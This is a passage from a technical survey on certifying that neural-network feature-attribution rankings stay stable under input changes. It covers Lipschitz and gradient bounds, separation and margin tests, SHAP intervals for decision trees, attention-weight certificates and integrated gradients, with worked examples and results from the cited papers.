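| Constant limits | 1,091 (0.2 s) | 12,515 (115 s) | 79,275 | 12,502,332 |
| Linear relaxation | 688 (5 s) | 5,473 (8 s) | 18,638 (11 s) | 1,049,448 (30 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 397 (52 s) | 5,459 (60 s) | not run | not run |

Splitting lowered the bound by 42% on the fully connected network, which has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of splitting lowered it by less than 0.3%. The advantage of linear relaxation over constant limits grew with depth, from a factor of about 4 on the smaller CIFAR-10 network to about 12 on the larger one. The true constants for these networks are unknown, so the table shows which bound is tighter but not how close any bound is to the true constant.

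A Lipschitz constant is also only indirect evidence about rankings. A bound of 397 for an MNIST image means that, anywhere in the region, the absolute derivatives for any class average at most about 0.5 over the 784 pixels. The bound does not show which pixels have larger derivatives, and it gives no lower limit for any derivative. Bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for every derivative before combining them into this single bound, but Shi and colleagues report only the combined bound for the image datasets.

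In tests by Shi and colleagues on synthetic data with 16 inputs, the bounds loosened quickly as the region grew. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, every local method they tried gave the same bound, 15.49, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. At 0.1, constant limits gave 20.25 and linear relaxation gave 17.45, which splitting reduced to 16.30. At 0.2, the three figures were 65.28, 40.34 and 32.70. The product of layer norms, which ignores the region, was 33.02, so at 0.2 both local methods did worse than this product unless splitting was used.

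In one of these tests, on a network of depth 2, *RecurJac* gave a tighter bound (15.45) than linear relaxation without splitting (16.00). The exact value was 15.42. The proof that the lines are the tightest possible applies to a single neuron with given limits, and the two programs presumably started from different pre-activation limits.

Shi and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset is closer to a ranking certificate because it uses the bounds on individual derivatives. The network predicts whether a person has a high income, and it has four layers with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. For each person and each of five numerical features, they varied that feature over its full range in the data and held the others fixed. A positive lower bound on the derivative proves that raising the feature always raises the score for high income.

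They proved this for weekly working hours in 98 of 100 people, for years of education in 58, for age in 40, for capital loss in 7 and for capital gain in 5. Constant limits proved it for 95, 55, 32, 4 and 0 people, in the same order. Neither method proved that the score always falls as any of these features rises. The unproven cases could be real changes of sign or the result of loose limits, and the test does not distinguish between them. The test is also easier than certifying a box, because only one feature moves at a time. Still, a ranking by absolute score needs a proven sign when its proof relies on signed derivatives.

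### Exact methods and their limits

Jordan and Dimakis compute the Lipschitz constant exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. For the second neuron of the three-input network, the constraint is

−0.3(1 − a) ≤ 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.5a.

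Setting a to 1 restricts the search to inputs where the pre-activation is at least zero, and setting a to 0 restricts the search to inputs where the pre-activation is at most zero. The gradient is (2 + 2a, 1 + 2a, 0.5). Because a appears in both the input constraint and two of the derivatives, the search excludes impossible combinations such as (2, 3, 0.5). In a deeper network, a few linear inequalities can also express the product of a derivative and a neuron's state if both have known limits. The exact method therefore begins with the same bound propagation as the approximate methods, to find those limits.

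Even the exact method gives the wrong answer for g(x), because it relies on general position. At x = 0 both pre-activations are zero, so the constraints allow both neurons to be on, and the program returns a slope of 2. That answer would be correct for the slightly different function ReLU(x + 0.01) − ReLU(−x), which has slope 2 between −0.01 and 0.

Jordan and Dimakis used their exact values to measure the errors of faster methods. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The exact calculation took 69 seconds on average, with a spread of 70 seconds. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds and overestimated the constant by 63%. Letting each a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which took 0.2 seconds to solve and overestimated the constant by 39%. The largest gradient found at random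 points was 42% too small, so sampling would have made these networks look more stable than they are.

Exact computation soon becomes impractical. In Shi and colleagues' tests on the 64-neuron synthetic network, the mixed-integer method took 8 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 404 seconds at 0.05, and did not finish within 1,000 seconds at 0.1. On their small fully connected MNIST network, it timed out after two minutes with an upper bound of 14,219, more than four times the product of layer norms.

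Better software can help with particular networks, but Jordan and Dimakis prove that no fast method can estimate the Lipschitz constant accurately for every network. Their proof relates the Lipschitz constant to the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is hard even to approximate. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. If the hypothesis holds, then for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about d^(1−c) of the true Lipschitz constant, where d is the size of the network's description. On some networks, any fast method is therefore off by a factor almost as large as d.

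The theorem covers Lipschitz constants with input changes measured in the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 constant matters more for rankings because it equals the largest absolute value of any single derivative in the region. A fast algorithm that tightly bounded every derivative in every network would also give this constant, so the theorem rules out such an algorithm. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and most trained networks may be much easier to bound. A ranking proof also may not need tight bounds if the scores are far apart.

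In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and add a test that can show that the bound is exact. The optimisation problems are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the explained input. Most of the saving presumably comes from neurons that stay on or off throughout that neighbourhood, since they need no ReLU there.

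### Larger networks

The largest networks Shi and colleagues tested in 2022 had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They reported that the method was still difficult to scale to ImageNet networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as ResNet. They considered only the ℓ∞ norm and expected much looser bounds in other norms such as ℓ2.

Verifiers for network outputs have since become much faster. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a system that speeds up existing bound propagation methods. One such method is DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron's value above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. For a given architecture, Scepter computes in advance which coefficients must be zero and which repeat, then generates a GPU program that users can rerun with different weights and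 input regions.

Singh and colleagues used Scepter to run DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. The other DeepPoly programs they tested finished networks of at most about 968,000 neurons. Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, one of the programs on which Shi and colleagues built theirs. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter split the input region to prove 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

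These proofs concern outputs, so they need only the forward half of the gradient algorithm. A gradient verifier of this size would also need the backward multiplication and a relaxation for its products. This looks feasible under Shi and colleagues' formulation, which treats the gradient calculation as an extension of the original network and applies the same kind of bound propagation to both. But Scepter, though faster than the general program, computes the same bounds apart from rounding, so any neuron that is unstable under DeepPoly's bounds remains unstable.

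## When bounds prove that one feature ranks above another

Over the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.1, the three-input network has gradient intervals of [2, 4], [1, 3] and [0.5, 0.5]. All three derivatives are positive there, so the signed and absolute rankings agree. The third interval lies below the other two, which proves that feature 3 ranks last at every point of the box. Feature 1 also ranks above feature 2 throughout the box, but their intervals overlap, so proving this requires a bound on the difference between their scores.

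### Comparing two intervals

Let L_i and U_i be sound lower and upper bounds on the score of feature i over the input region B. Interval separation is the test

L_i > U_j.

If it holds, then at every x′ in B

a_i(x′) ≥ L_i > U_j ≥ a_j(x′),

so feature i ranks above feature j throughout the region. The proof uses no property of the network or the attribution method, so the test works for any scores with known bounds. For a ranking by absolute score, L_i and U_i must bound |a_i|. A signed interval of [−3, 1], for example, becomes an absolute interval of [0, 3].

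The order of two features can be stable even when their exact intervals are not separated, as in the example. Feature 1's score falls to 2 only where the second neuron is off, and feature 2's score reaches 3 only where that neuron is on. The test therefore compares scores at two different inputs, L₁ = 2 and U₂ = 3. More computation cannot separate the intervals, because they are already exact.

Separation proves the full order in this network only for radii below 0.025. At those radii, both neurons stay on and the intervals are the single values 4, 3 and 0.5. Any larger box contains points where the second neuron is off, which widens the first two intervals to [2, 4] and [1, 3], so they overlap.

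Splitting the unstable neuron into its two cases leaves a single gradient in each, (2, 1, 0.5) or (4, 3, 0.5), so separation proves the full order in both. The features have to be compared within each case, because merging the cases into one interval per feature makes the intervals overlap again.

### Bounding the difference

The pairwise margin of features i and j is the difference between their scores at the same input,

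m_ij(x′) = a_i(x′) − a_j(x′).

The margin test computes a sound lower bound on the difference between feature i's attribution score and feature j's over the region. If the bound is positive, feature i ranks above feature j throughout the region.

In the box of radius 0.1, the network's gradient is (2 + 2d, 1 + 2d, 0.5), where d is 1 if the second neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The same d appears in the first two scores, so

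m₁₂ = (2 + 2d) − (1 + 2d) = 1

whatever its value. The margin between features 2 and 3 is 0.5 + 2d, which is at least 0.5. Together these two margins prove the full order.

The argument holds as long as the first neuron stays on, which it does for every radius below 2/7 (about 0.286). This is more than eleven times the limit for separation. No method could prove the ranking for a larger radius, because any larger box has a corner where both neurons are off, so all three derivatives are zero and the features tie.

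In a general network, the margin is a weighted sum of gradient entries, with weight 1 for feature i and −1 for feature j, so a program can bound it directly as one output. With interval propagation, the program subtracts the two features' first-layer weights before multiplying by any interval. In the example, feature 1 has weights of 2 and 2 in the two neurons, and feature 2 has weights of 1 and 2. The differences are 1 and 0, so the margin is 1 × 1 + [0, 1] × 0 = 1. Computing each feature's gradient interval first and then subtracting gives [2, 4] − [1, 3] = [−1, 3].

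This early subtraction never gives a looser result than bounding the two scores separately, but it only cancels what the two features share in the first layer. Interval propagation has already lost the dependencies between neurons in later layers before it reaches that layer. Linear bound propagation keeps more of them because it expresses the margin in terms of the derivatives at each later layer. In the method of Shi and colleagues, the gradient calculation ends with a sum of absolute derivatives, and the absolute values need their own relaxation. A margin of signed scores would not need that relaxation because it is already linear.

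Ranking features by absolute score requires two such bounds, one on a_i − a_j and one on a_i + a_j. If both quantities are positive, then a_i exceeds both a_j and −a_j, so |a_i| > |a_j|. This works even if a_j changes sign within the region. If a_i is negative, both quantities must be negative instead.

The benefit of the margin test depends on how similarly the two scores depend on the input. Suppose each score is a linear function of the input, with weight vectors w_i and w_j, and the region is an ℓ∞ box of radius ε. Separation requires a gap at the centre larger than ε(‖w_i‖₁ + ‖w_j‖₁), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, while the margin test requires one larger than ε‖w_i − w_j‖₁. These thresholds are equal if the scores have no input coordinates in common. If the weight vectors are identical, any positive gap is enough for the margin test. For long vectors of independent,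 normally distributed weights of equal variance, the margin test certifies a radius about 1.4 times as large as separation does.

### SHAP intervals for decision trees

The same reasoning applies when the intervals cover uncertainty about the training data. Zhu and colleagues bound the SHAP scores of a fixed decision tree when a few training cases of unknown class are added. Each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the values stored in the tree's leaves, so the margin between two scores is also a weighted sum, with each weight equal to the difference between the two features' weights. Their algorithm for bounding a score can therefore bound the margin if it uses these weights.

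They recommend margins for ranking because the ends of different intervals can come from different leaf values. The algorithm assigns the extra cases one at a time, each to the leaf where it shifts the chosen score the most, and repeats this separately for each end of each interval. With two extra cases, the lower end for one feature and the upper end for another may place them in different leaves, so comparing those ends can amount to assuming four extra cases.

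Zhu and colleagues leave a detailed study of margins to future work and use separation in their experiments. In one, a decision tree predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. The table shows absolute SHAP scores, with intervals that allow for two extra training cases, for a patient the tree classifies as non-diabetic.

| Feature | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
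| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |
| Diabetes pedigree (family history) | 0.021 | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| Pregnancies | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.005 |
| Blood pressure | 0.003 | 0.002 to 0.004 |

Glucose and body mass index (BMI) both stay above age in importance, so the top-2 set is stable. Zhu and colleagues say that either of the two could become the most important feature, but the overlap between their bounds does not prove this. There may be no placement of the extra cases that puts BMI above glucose. Both signed scores stay negative, so the difference between their magnitudes is a difference of two weighted sums. For a single tree, the algorithm finds exact limits, and bounding this difference would settle whether BMI can rank above glucose.

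For a second patient, pedigree counts towards diabetes and BMI counts against it. The difference in the sizes of their scores is then the sum of the signed scores, which is the margin to bound. Separation was enough here to prove that pedigree ranks above BMI, because the lower limit on pedigree's size was 0.099 and the upper limit on BMI's was 0.095.

Zhu and colleagues also average the interval limits over random placements of the extra cases. For the first patient, this narrows the intervals to 0.135–0.138 for glucose and 0.128–0.131 for BMI, so they no longer overlap. But a particular placement can move a score outside its averaged interval, so the gap does not certify that glucose ranks above BMI.

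### Attention weights

In a transformer, each attention head gives every token a set of nonnegative weights, summing to 1, over the tokens it draws information from. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies which tokens receive the most weight when the vectors that represent the text change slightly. Attention weights differ from gradient attributions, but certifying their ranks poses the same problem.

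One of Zhang and colleagues' tests uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights have intervals of [0.45, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.15, 0.3]. The first two intervals overlap, so comparing them does not prove that the first weight is always larger than the second. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second, so the first is always larger. Zhang and colleagues automate this reasoning with a small linear program, which maximises the second weight minus the first over all weights that lie in their intervals and sum to 1. If the maximum is negative, the first weight always ranks above the second. They run the same program on every pair within the top k to certify the order there.

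This linear program improves on separation only by narrowing the intervals. If the fixed sum is first used to narrow every interval, as with the limit of 0.4 above, separation gives the same answer. The program still lets the weights vary independently apart from their sum, so one can be at its upper limit while another is at its lower limit if the sum allows it, even though a single change to the input determines all of them.

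Another of their tests bounds a true pairwise margin. The head computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which preserves their order. To certify the largest weight, it is therefore enough to compare raw scores. In the first layer of some transformers, each raw score is a product of linear functions of the input. The difference between two raw scores is then a quadratic polynomial. Write t for the input change divided by the radius, so that every entry of t lies between −1 and 1. The challenger's score minus the leader's has the form

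p(t) = c + Σ b_k t_k + Σ H_kk t_k² + 2 Σ H_kl t_k t_l,

where the last sum runs over pairs with k < l. Since t_k² lies between 0 and 1, and t_k t_l lies between −1 and 1,

p(t) ≤ c + Σ |b_k| + Σ max(0, H_kk) + 2 Σ |H_kl|.

If the right-hand side is negative for every other feature, the top-ranked feature keeps the largest weight throughout the box. Terms that the two raw scores share cancel in the coefficients before the bound takes absolute values.

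On a small synthetic transformer, the margin test certified the same share of cases as the share in which an attack found no change, at all six radii. The test therefore missed no measurable share of the robust cases. CROWN, a standard form of linear bound propagation, certified a share about 28 percentage points lower on average.

### A radius from a gap and a rate of change

A margin can also be certified from its value at the explained input and a limit on how fast it changes. Let g be the margin m_ij at x, with g > 0. Suppose that, within radius R of x, the margin changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then

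m_ij(x′) ≥ g − M‖x′ − x‖,

which is positive at any distance below g/M. The certified radius is the smaller of g/M and R, because M may not hold beyond R. Gu and colleagues prove a version of this result for class activation maps, whose scores are continuous even in a ReLU network. To certify an unchanged top-k set, they take the smallest g/M over all pairs of one location inside the set and one outside.

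For raw gradients of a ReLU network, there is usually no finite M. In the example, the margin between features 2 and 3 is 2.5 where the second neuron is on and 0.5 where it is off. Two points on opposite sides of the kink can be arbitrarily close, so the change in margin per unit of distance has no upper limit. Before the kink, the margin is constant and M is 0, which certifies the order only up to a radius of 0.025. The margin is still positive after the jump, but a bound based on M cannot certify the order there.

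The margin between features 1 and 2 has no jump at the second neuron's kink, so M for that margin stays at 0 up to 2/7. Such exact cancellation is presumably rare in trained networks. The Lipschitz constants that Shi and colleagues compute cannot supply M either, because they bound how fast the network's outputs change, and certifying a gradient ranking requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes.

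With smooth activations, the second derivatives provide that limit. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. When input k moves, the margin m_ij changes at the rate H_ik − H_jk. For an ℓ∞ box, M is therefore the largest value in the region of

Σ_k |H_ik − H_jk|.

For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the same list of differences replaces the sum. If the only information available is that the largest singular value of H is at most λ throughout the region, √2·λ can serve as M for the ℓ2 norm. Measuring the largest singular value only at the explained input does not establish this bound.

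If softplus with β = 10 replaces both ReLUs in the three-input network, the margin between features 1 and 2 is the slope of the first neuron's softplus, which is almost exactly 1 at the origin. The softplus's second derivative is at most β/4 = 2.5, and the neuron's pre-activation changes by at most 3.5 per unit of ℓ∞ distance. This gives M = 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75 everywhere and a certified radius of about 0.114.

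The limit M can be smaller if it only has to hold within a box of radius R around the input. For R = 0.23, the first pre-activation stays above 0.19, where softplus curves less, and M falls to about 3.8. The ratio g/M is then 0.26, which is larger than R, so the certificate covers the whole box. Increasing R to 0.25 includes more strongly curved parts of the softplus, so M rises to about 6.1 and the certified radius drops to 0.165.

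The margin of the softened network is positive at every input because softplus always has a positive slope, so all of these radii are far smaller than the true one. The M that holds everywhere is proportional to β. At β = 100, where softplus is much closer to a ReLU, it certifies a radius of only 0.0114. A certificate for the softened network also does not apply to the original network.

### Many features

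The complete ranking is certified if the margin between each feature and the next is positive throughout the region. This requires n − 1 margin bounds for n features. Separation requires 2n bounds, a lower and an upper limit for each feature, but those limits can be used to compare any pair.

A failed test between neighbouring features can leave other pairs uncertified too. Suppose a margin bound proves that feature 2 stays above feature 3, but the test for features 1 and 2 fails. Feature 1 might then fall below both of the others, so certifying {1, 2} above {3} requires a separate test for features 1 and 3. In general, certifying a tiered order requires a margin bound for every pair with one feature in each of two neighbouring tiers.

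With separation, finding the tiers is quick. List the features by their original rank. A boundary after position k is certified if

min(L₁, …, L_k) > max(U_(k+1), …, U_n).

A program can check every position by going through the list once from each end, keeping the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound so far. For the six features in the diabetes table, the boundaries after positions 2, 3 and 4 pass. This gives

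{glucose, BMI} > {age} > {pedigree} > {pregnancies, blood pressure}.

A single boundary after position k certifies the top-k set. Gu and colleagues use this test but allow equality. The separation test needs only two limits per feature, whereas the margin test needs a separate bound for every pair of one feature inside the set and one outside. A program can run the separation test first and compute margins only for pairs whose intervals overlap.

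To certify that the original top k stay in the top k₂, Gu and colleagues replace the largest upper bound outside the set with the (k₂ − k + 1)th largest. For k = 15 and k₂ = 20, this is the sixth largest. If every lower bound inside the set is at least that high, at most five outside locations can ever pass any of the original 15, so all 15 stay in the top 20.

These tests either pass or fail for the set as a whole, even if only one feature near the cutoff is in doubt. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, count how many of the original top K features are certain to stay. Feature i stays if fewer than K other features satisfy

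U_j ≥ L_i.

Any feature that outranks feature i somewhere in the region must satisfy this inequality, so fewer than K features can rank above it at any point in the region. If s features pass the test, the new top-K set always shares at least s features with the original. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, is then at least s/(2K − s).

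The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Ladner and Althoff describe it as both, because the features that could outrank feature i may never do so at the same input. The count can also understate the overlap. If three features all have the interval [1, 3] and K is 2, no feature passes, but at least one of the original top two must remain because only one other feature could replace them.

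A second count captures this by ruling out features outside the original top K. An outside feature cannot enter the new top K if at least K features have lower bounds above its upper bound. If q outside features could still enter, at least K − q of the original features stay. The larger of the two counts gives the better guarantee.

Ladner and Althoff apply their rule to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a long list of features that people can label. Only a few features are active at once, and the labels of the strongest describe what the model is representing. For retrained autoencoders at one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay there, which guarantees a Jaccard index of about 0.05 to 0.08.

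Before the final activation function, each feature's score is a linear function of the model's activations. Ladner and Althoff's intervals for these scores are therefore exact over a box, but comparing the intervals ignores that the scores depend on the same activations. The exact margin between two features would be just as easy to compute from the difference between their weights. Replacing U_j ≥ L_i with the condition that the margin between i and j can reach zero or below would give a stronger rule. If most pairs of features have roughly unrelated weights, the radius would increase by around the factor of 1.4 calculated above.

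### Searching for the largest radius

Each of these tests checks one region of fixed size. A ranking that is stable in one region is also stable in any smaller region inside it, so a program can look for the largest radius by repeated halving. It keeps one radius that has passed and a larger one that has failed, tests the midpoint, and replaces whichever of the two had the same result. Twenty steps narrow a search range of 0 to 1 to a width of about one millionth.

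For the three-input network, the margin test fails at 0.5, passes at 0.25, fails at 0.375 and 0.3125, and passes at 0.28125. The search converges to 2/7 with this test and to 0.025 with the separation test.

The program must return the lower end, since that radius has passed the test. Gu and colleagues' published pseudocode swaps the two updates and returns the upper end. A program that followed it literally would report a certified radius of 1 if every test failed. Gu and colleagues report a radius of 0.0009 for one traffic sign, so their own program presumably returns the lower end.

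The search may stop too early if the bounds do not loosen steadily as the region grows. Some relaxation methods choose new lines at each radius, so a test can fail at one radius and pass at a larger one. The returned radius is still valid, but it may not be the largest the test could certify.

For the tree intervals, the number of extra training cases serves as the radius. Zhu and colleagues suggest increasing this number and recording the share of patients or other cases whose top-k set remains certified. A user can then report the largest number of extra training cases for which this share stays above a chosen level.

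### When a test fails

A failed test does not show that the ranking changes. Separation fails in the three-input network at radius 0.1, although the order is stable there, and the margin test can fail in the same way. Adding 0.5x₂ to the earlier function g gives

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + 0.5x₂,

which equals x₁ + 0.5x₂, so feature 1 ranks first in every region. But interval propagation again puts the first derivative between 0 and 2 if x₁ can change sign. The margin then lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the test fails.

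A case is undecided if a certificate cannot prove its ranking stable and an attack cannot reorder it. The number of undecided cases depends on the method. In GPT-2's first layer, at a radius of 0.001, an attack changed the most heavily weighted token in 27.3% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their method certified 70.2% and left 2.5% undecided. For the same model and radius, plain interval propagation certified 52.3% and left 20.4% undecided.

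In the second layer, the paper's own method certified 47.9% and left 30.2% undecided. The certified results are not strictly proven, because the calculation relies on an error estimate from sampled points, enlarged by a safety factor.

A low certified rate does not prove instability, because some of the uncertified cases may be undecided. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified the most heavily weighted token in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. They conclude that the two heads differ greatly in robustness. The certificates alone prove only that the first head is stable, but the conclusion is plausible because few first-layer cases were undecided at twice that radius.

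The low count in the autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Ladner and Althoff attribute it mainly to the language model, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of tests that replaced a single word with a synonym. But their counting rule ignores dependencies between features, so some of the other 17 or 18 features may also stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

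## Certifying attribution scores built from gradients and activations

Saliency software usually displays the absolute values of the derivatives, their products with the input, their averages along a path, or scores from a late layer of the network, rather than the signed derivatives. Sound bounds can be computed for all of these scores, but some of the calculations loosen the bounds considerably.

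### Absolute gradients

Suppose the derivative for one feature lies between L and U throughout the region. Its absolute value then lies in

- [L, U] if L ≥ 0
- [−U, −L] if U ≤ 0
- [0, max(−L, U)] if L < 0 < U.

When the interval for a_i crosses zero, the lower limit on the absolute score is zero, so separation can never prove that feature i ranks above another feature, though it can still prove that feature i ranks below one. The margins a_i − a_j and a_i + a_j do not help prove a higher rank either, because they can have the same sign only where a_i also has that sign.

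But a derivative that changes sign may never come close to zero, because the derivatives of a ReLU network jump. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 5·max(0, x₁) − 2x₁ + x₂.

Suppose a network's gradient is (−2, 1) where x₁ is negative and (3, 1) where x₁ is positive. The absolute score of feature 1 is then 2 or 3, always above feature 2's score of 1. But an interval covering both cases, [−2, 3], becomes [0, 3] after taking absolute values. This contains 1, so it can't prove that feature 1 ranks higher. Analyzing the two states of the neuron that switches at x₁ = 0 separately proves the order in each. At x₁ = 0 itself, the Clarke Jacobian contains every first derivative from −2 to 3, including zero, so the certificate has to exclude that point or specify which derivative the software returns there.

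In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) give a practical reason to rank features by absolute value. They consider someone who slightly alters a financial record so that the explanation wrongly suggests the model relies on gender. On an income dataset and a credit dataset, they count an attack as successful if gender becomes one of the five features with the largest absolute gradients. Intervals on the absolute gradients can rule this out if at least five other features have lower limits above gender's upper limit. The signed gradient intervals of those five features must exclude zero, though gender's may include it.

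Wicker and colleagues compute gradient intervals by plain interval propagation, forward and then backward, which takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Their method does not handle pooling or batch-normalisation layers. It bounds the gradient of a loss function the user chooses, so to certify an explanation of the class score, the user must use that score as the function.

### Input times gradient

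In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its coefficient times its value. The corresponding score for a network is x_i·∂S/∂x_i. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this score a reasonable starting point for an attribution method.

In an ℓ∞ box of radius ε, input feature i lies between x_i − ε and x_i + ε, and its derivative lies between L_i and U_i. To multiply the two intervals, a program computes the four products of their endpoints and takes the smallest as the lower bound and the largest as the upper bound. Wicker and colleagues use the same rule in their backward pass, although their printed formulas reverse the two bounds.

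The result is sound, but it treats the input and the gradient as if they could vary independently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input network

S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

to illustrate a different problem, but it also shows this one. Its slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above. If x ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, multiplying the intervals gives [0.8, 1.2] × [0, 1] = [0, 1.2]. The true score never exceeds 1, because the slope is 0 at every input above 1. The limit of 1.2 combines the largest input with a slope that occurs only at smaller ones. Dividing the input range at 1 removes the slack, since the score lies between 0.8 and 1 on one side and equals 0 on the other.

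An input-times-gradient ranking can change even when the gradient is constant. The linear function 2x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (2, 1) everywhere, but its scores are 1 and 0.9 at (0.5, 0.9) and 0.9 and 0.95 at (0.45, 0.95). The difference between the scores, 2x₁ − x₂, is 0.1 at the first point and can fall by 3ε within a box of radius ε, so the order is certain only for radii below 1/30. Margins have no advantage over separation here because each score depends on a different input coordinate.

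### Rescaling

Software often divides all the absolute scores by the largest one before drawing a heatmap. This keeps the order of the features at any single input, because every score is divided by the same positive number. Dividing each feature's score by its own typical size produces a new ranking, which needs its own certificate.

Dividing by a common maximum can still make a ranking proof fail if a program computes a separate interval for each rescaled score. Suppose three scores have the intervals [6, 12], [4, 5] and [2, 3], which prove their order because they don't overlap. The maximum is between 6 and 12, so the second rescaled score is between 4/12 and 5/6, or 0.33 and 0.83, and the third is between 2/12 and 3/6, or 0.17 and 0.5. These intervals overlap because the second score's lower limit is divided by 12 and the third score's upper limit by 6, even though both scores have the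 same divisor at any actual input.

A program should therefore certify the order of the scores first and rescale them afterwards. Rescaling divides by the maximum score, so the maximum has to stay positive throughout the region. Where every score is zero, the division is undefined and the features tie.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the explained input x. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

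IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i(b + α(x − b)) dα.

The scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In their one-input network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output, although the gradient at the input is 0.

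Averaging along a path can also smooth out the jumps at kinks. Take the two-neuron network from the first section,

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, x₂ − 1),

with a baseline of (0, 0). For positive inputs,

IG₁ = 2x₁ and IG₂ = x₂ + 3·max(0, x₂ − 1).

At (1, 1), the plain gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (2, 4). This reverses the feature ranking, so the ranking can't be certified at any positive radius. The integrated-gradients scores at that point are 2 and 1, and they change continuously. In an ℓ∞ box of radius ε, the first feature's score is at least 2 − 2ε and the second's is at most 1 + 4ε. The first stays larger whenever ε < 1/6, so the ranking is stable for every radius below 1/6.

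Integrated gradients can still jump if its path runs along a kink in the network's function. For example, in a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is constant along the path from a zero baseline to the input, so integrated gradients equals input times gradient and jumps wherever that product does.

Certifying integrated gradients requires bounding gradients outside the input region, because each input has its own path from the baseline b. For a box of radius ε around x, the points a fraction α of the way along these paths form a box of radius αε around b + α(x − b).

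Let the region be the box of radius 0.1 around (1, 1). The second neuron is on at some points of these paths and off at others, so a single interval covering feature 2's derivative along all the paths is [1, 4]. Multiplying by x₂, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, puts feature 2's score between 0.9 and 4.4. This overlaps feature 1's interval of [1.8, 2.2].

Splitting the path into ten equal pieces is enough to prove the order. In the first nine pieces, the second coordinate is at most 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the second neuron is off and the derivative is exactly 1. In the last piece, the derivative lies in [1, 4]. The average derivative is therefore between 1 and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and the score is between 0.9 and 1.43. The upper bound of 1.43 is below 1.8 and slightly above the true maximum of 1.4.

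The gradient bounds must be computed separately for each piece, so a finer split takes more computation. In larger networks, the bounds on the score can stay somewhat loose even with a very fine split, because the limits for two pieces may come from two different inputs in the region, whereas a real score uses the gradients along a single path.

### Finite sums

Software usually replaces the integral with an average of the gradient at a finite number of points, typically 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. This average can rank the features differently from the integral. At (0.6, 1.01), the two-neuron network's exact scores are 1.2 for feature 1 and 1.04 for feature 2. With ten evenly spaced points, the last of them at the input, feature 2's derivative is 1 at nine points and 4 at the tenth. Its score becomes 1.01 × 1.3 ≈ 1.31, which puts it first. The average also jumps whenever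 a sampled point crosses a kink, even where the integral is continuous.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error from approximating integrated gradients with a finite sum. They divided the path at every point where a ReLU network moves from one linear piece to another. The gradient is constant between these points, so adding up the pieces gives the integral exactly. They then computed approximate scores for three CIFAR-10 networks, following the recommendation to use enough samples that the scores add up to roughly the change in the output. These scores were off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average. A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct, because errors in different features can cancel.

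Accuracy improved quickly with more samples. The average path crossed about 2,600 to 14,000 linear pieces, but the average image needed only 137 to 269 samples for its scores to stay consistently within 5% of the exact ones. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half weight, needed 92 to 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) chose 128 steps for AlexNet, an early image network, but compared the results with a 300-step sum rather than the exact integral.

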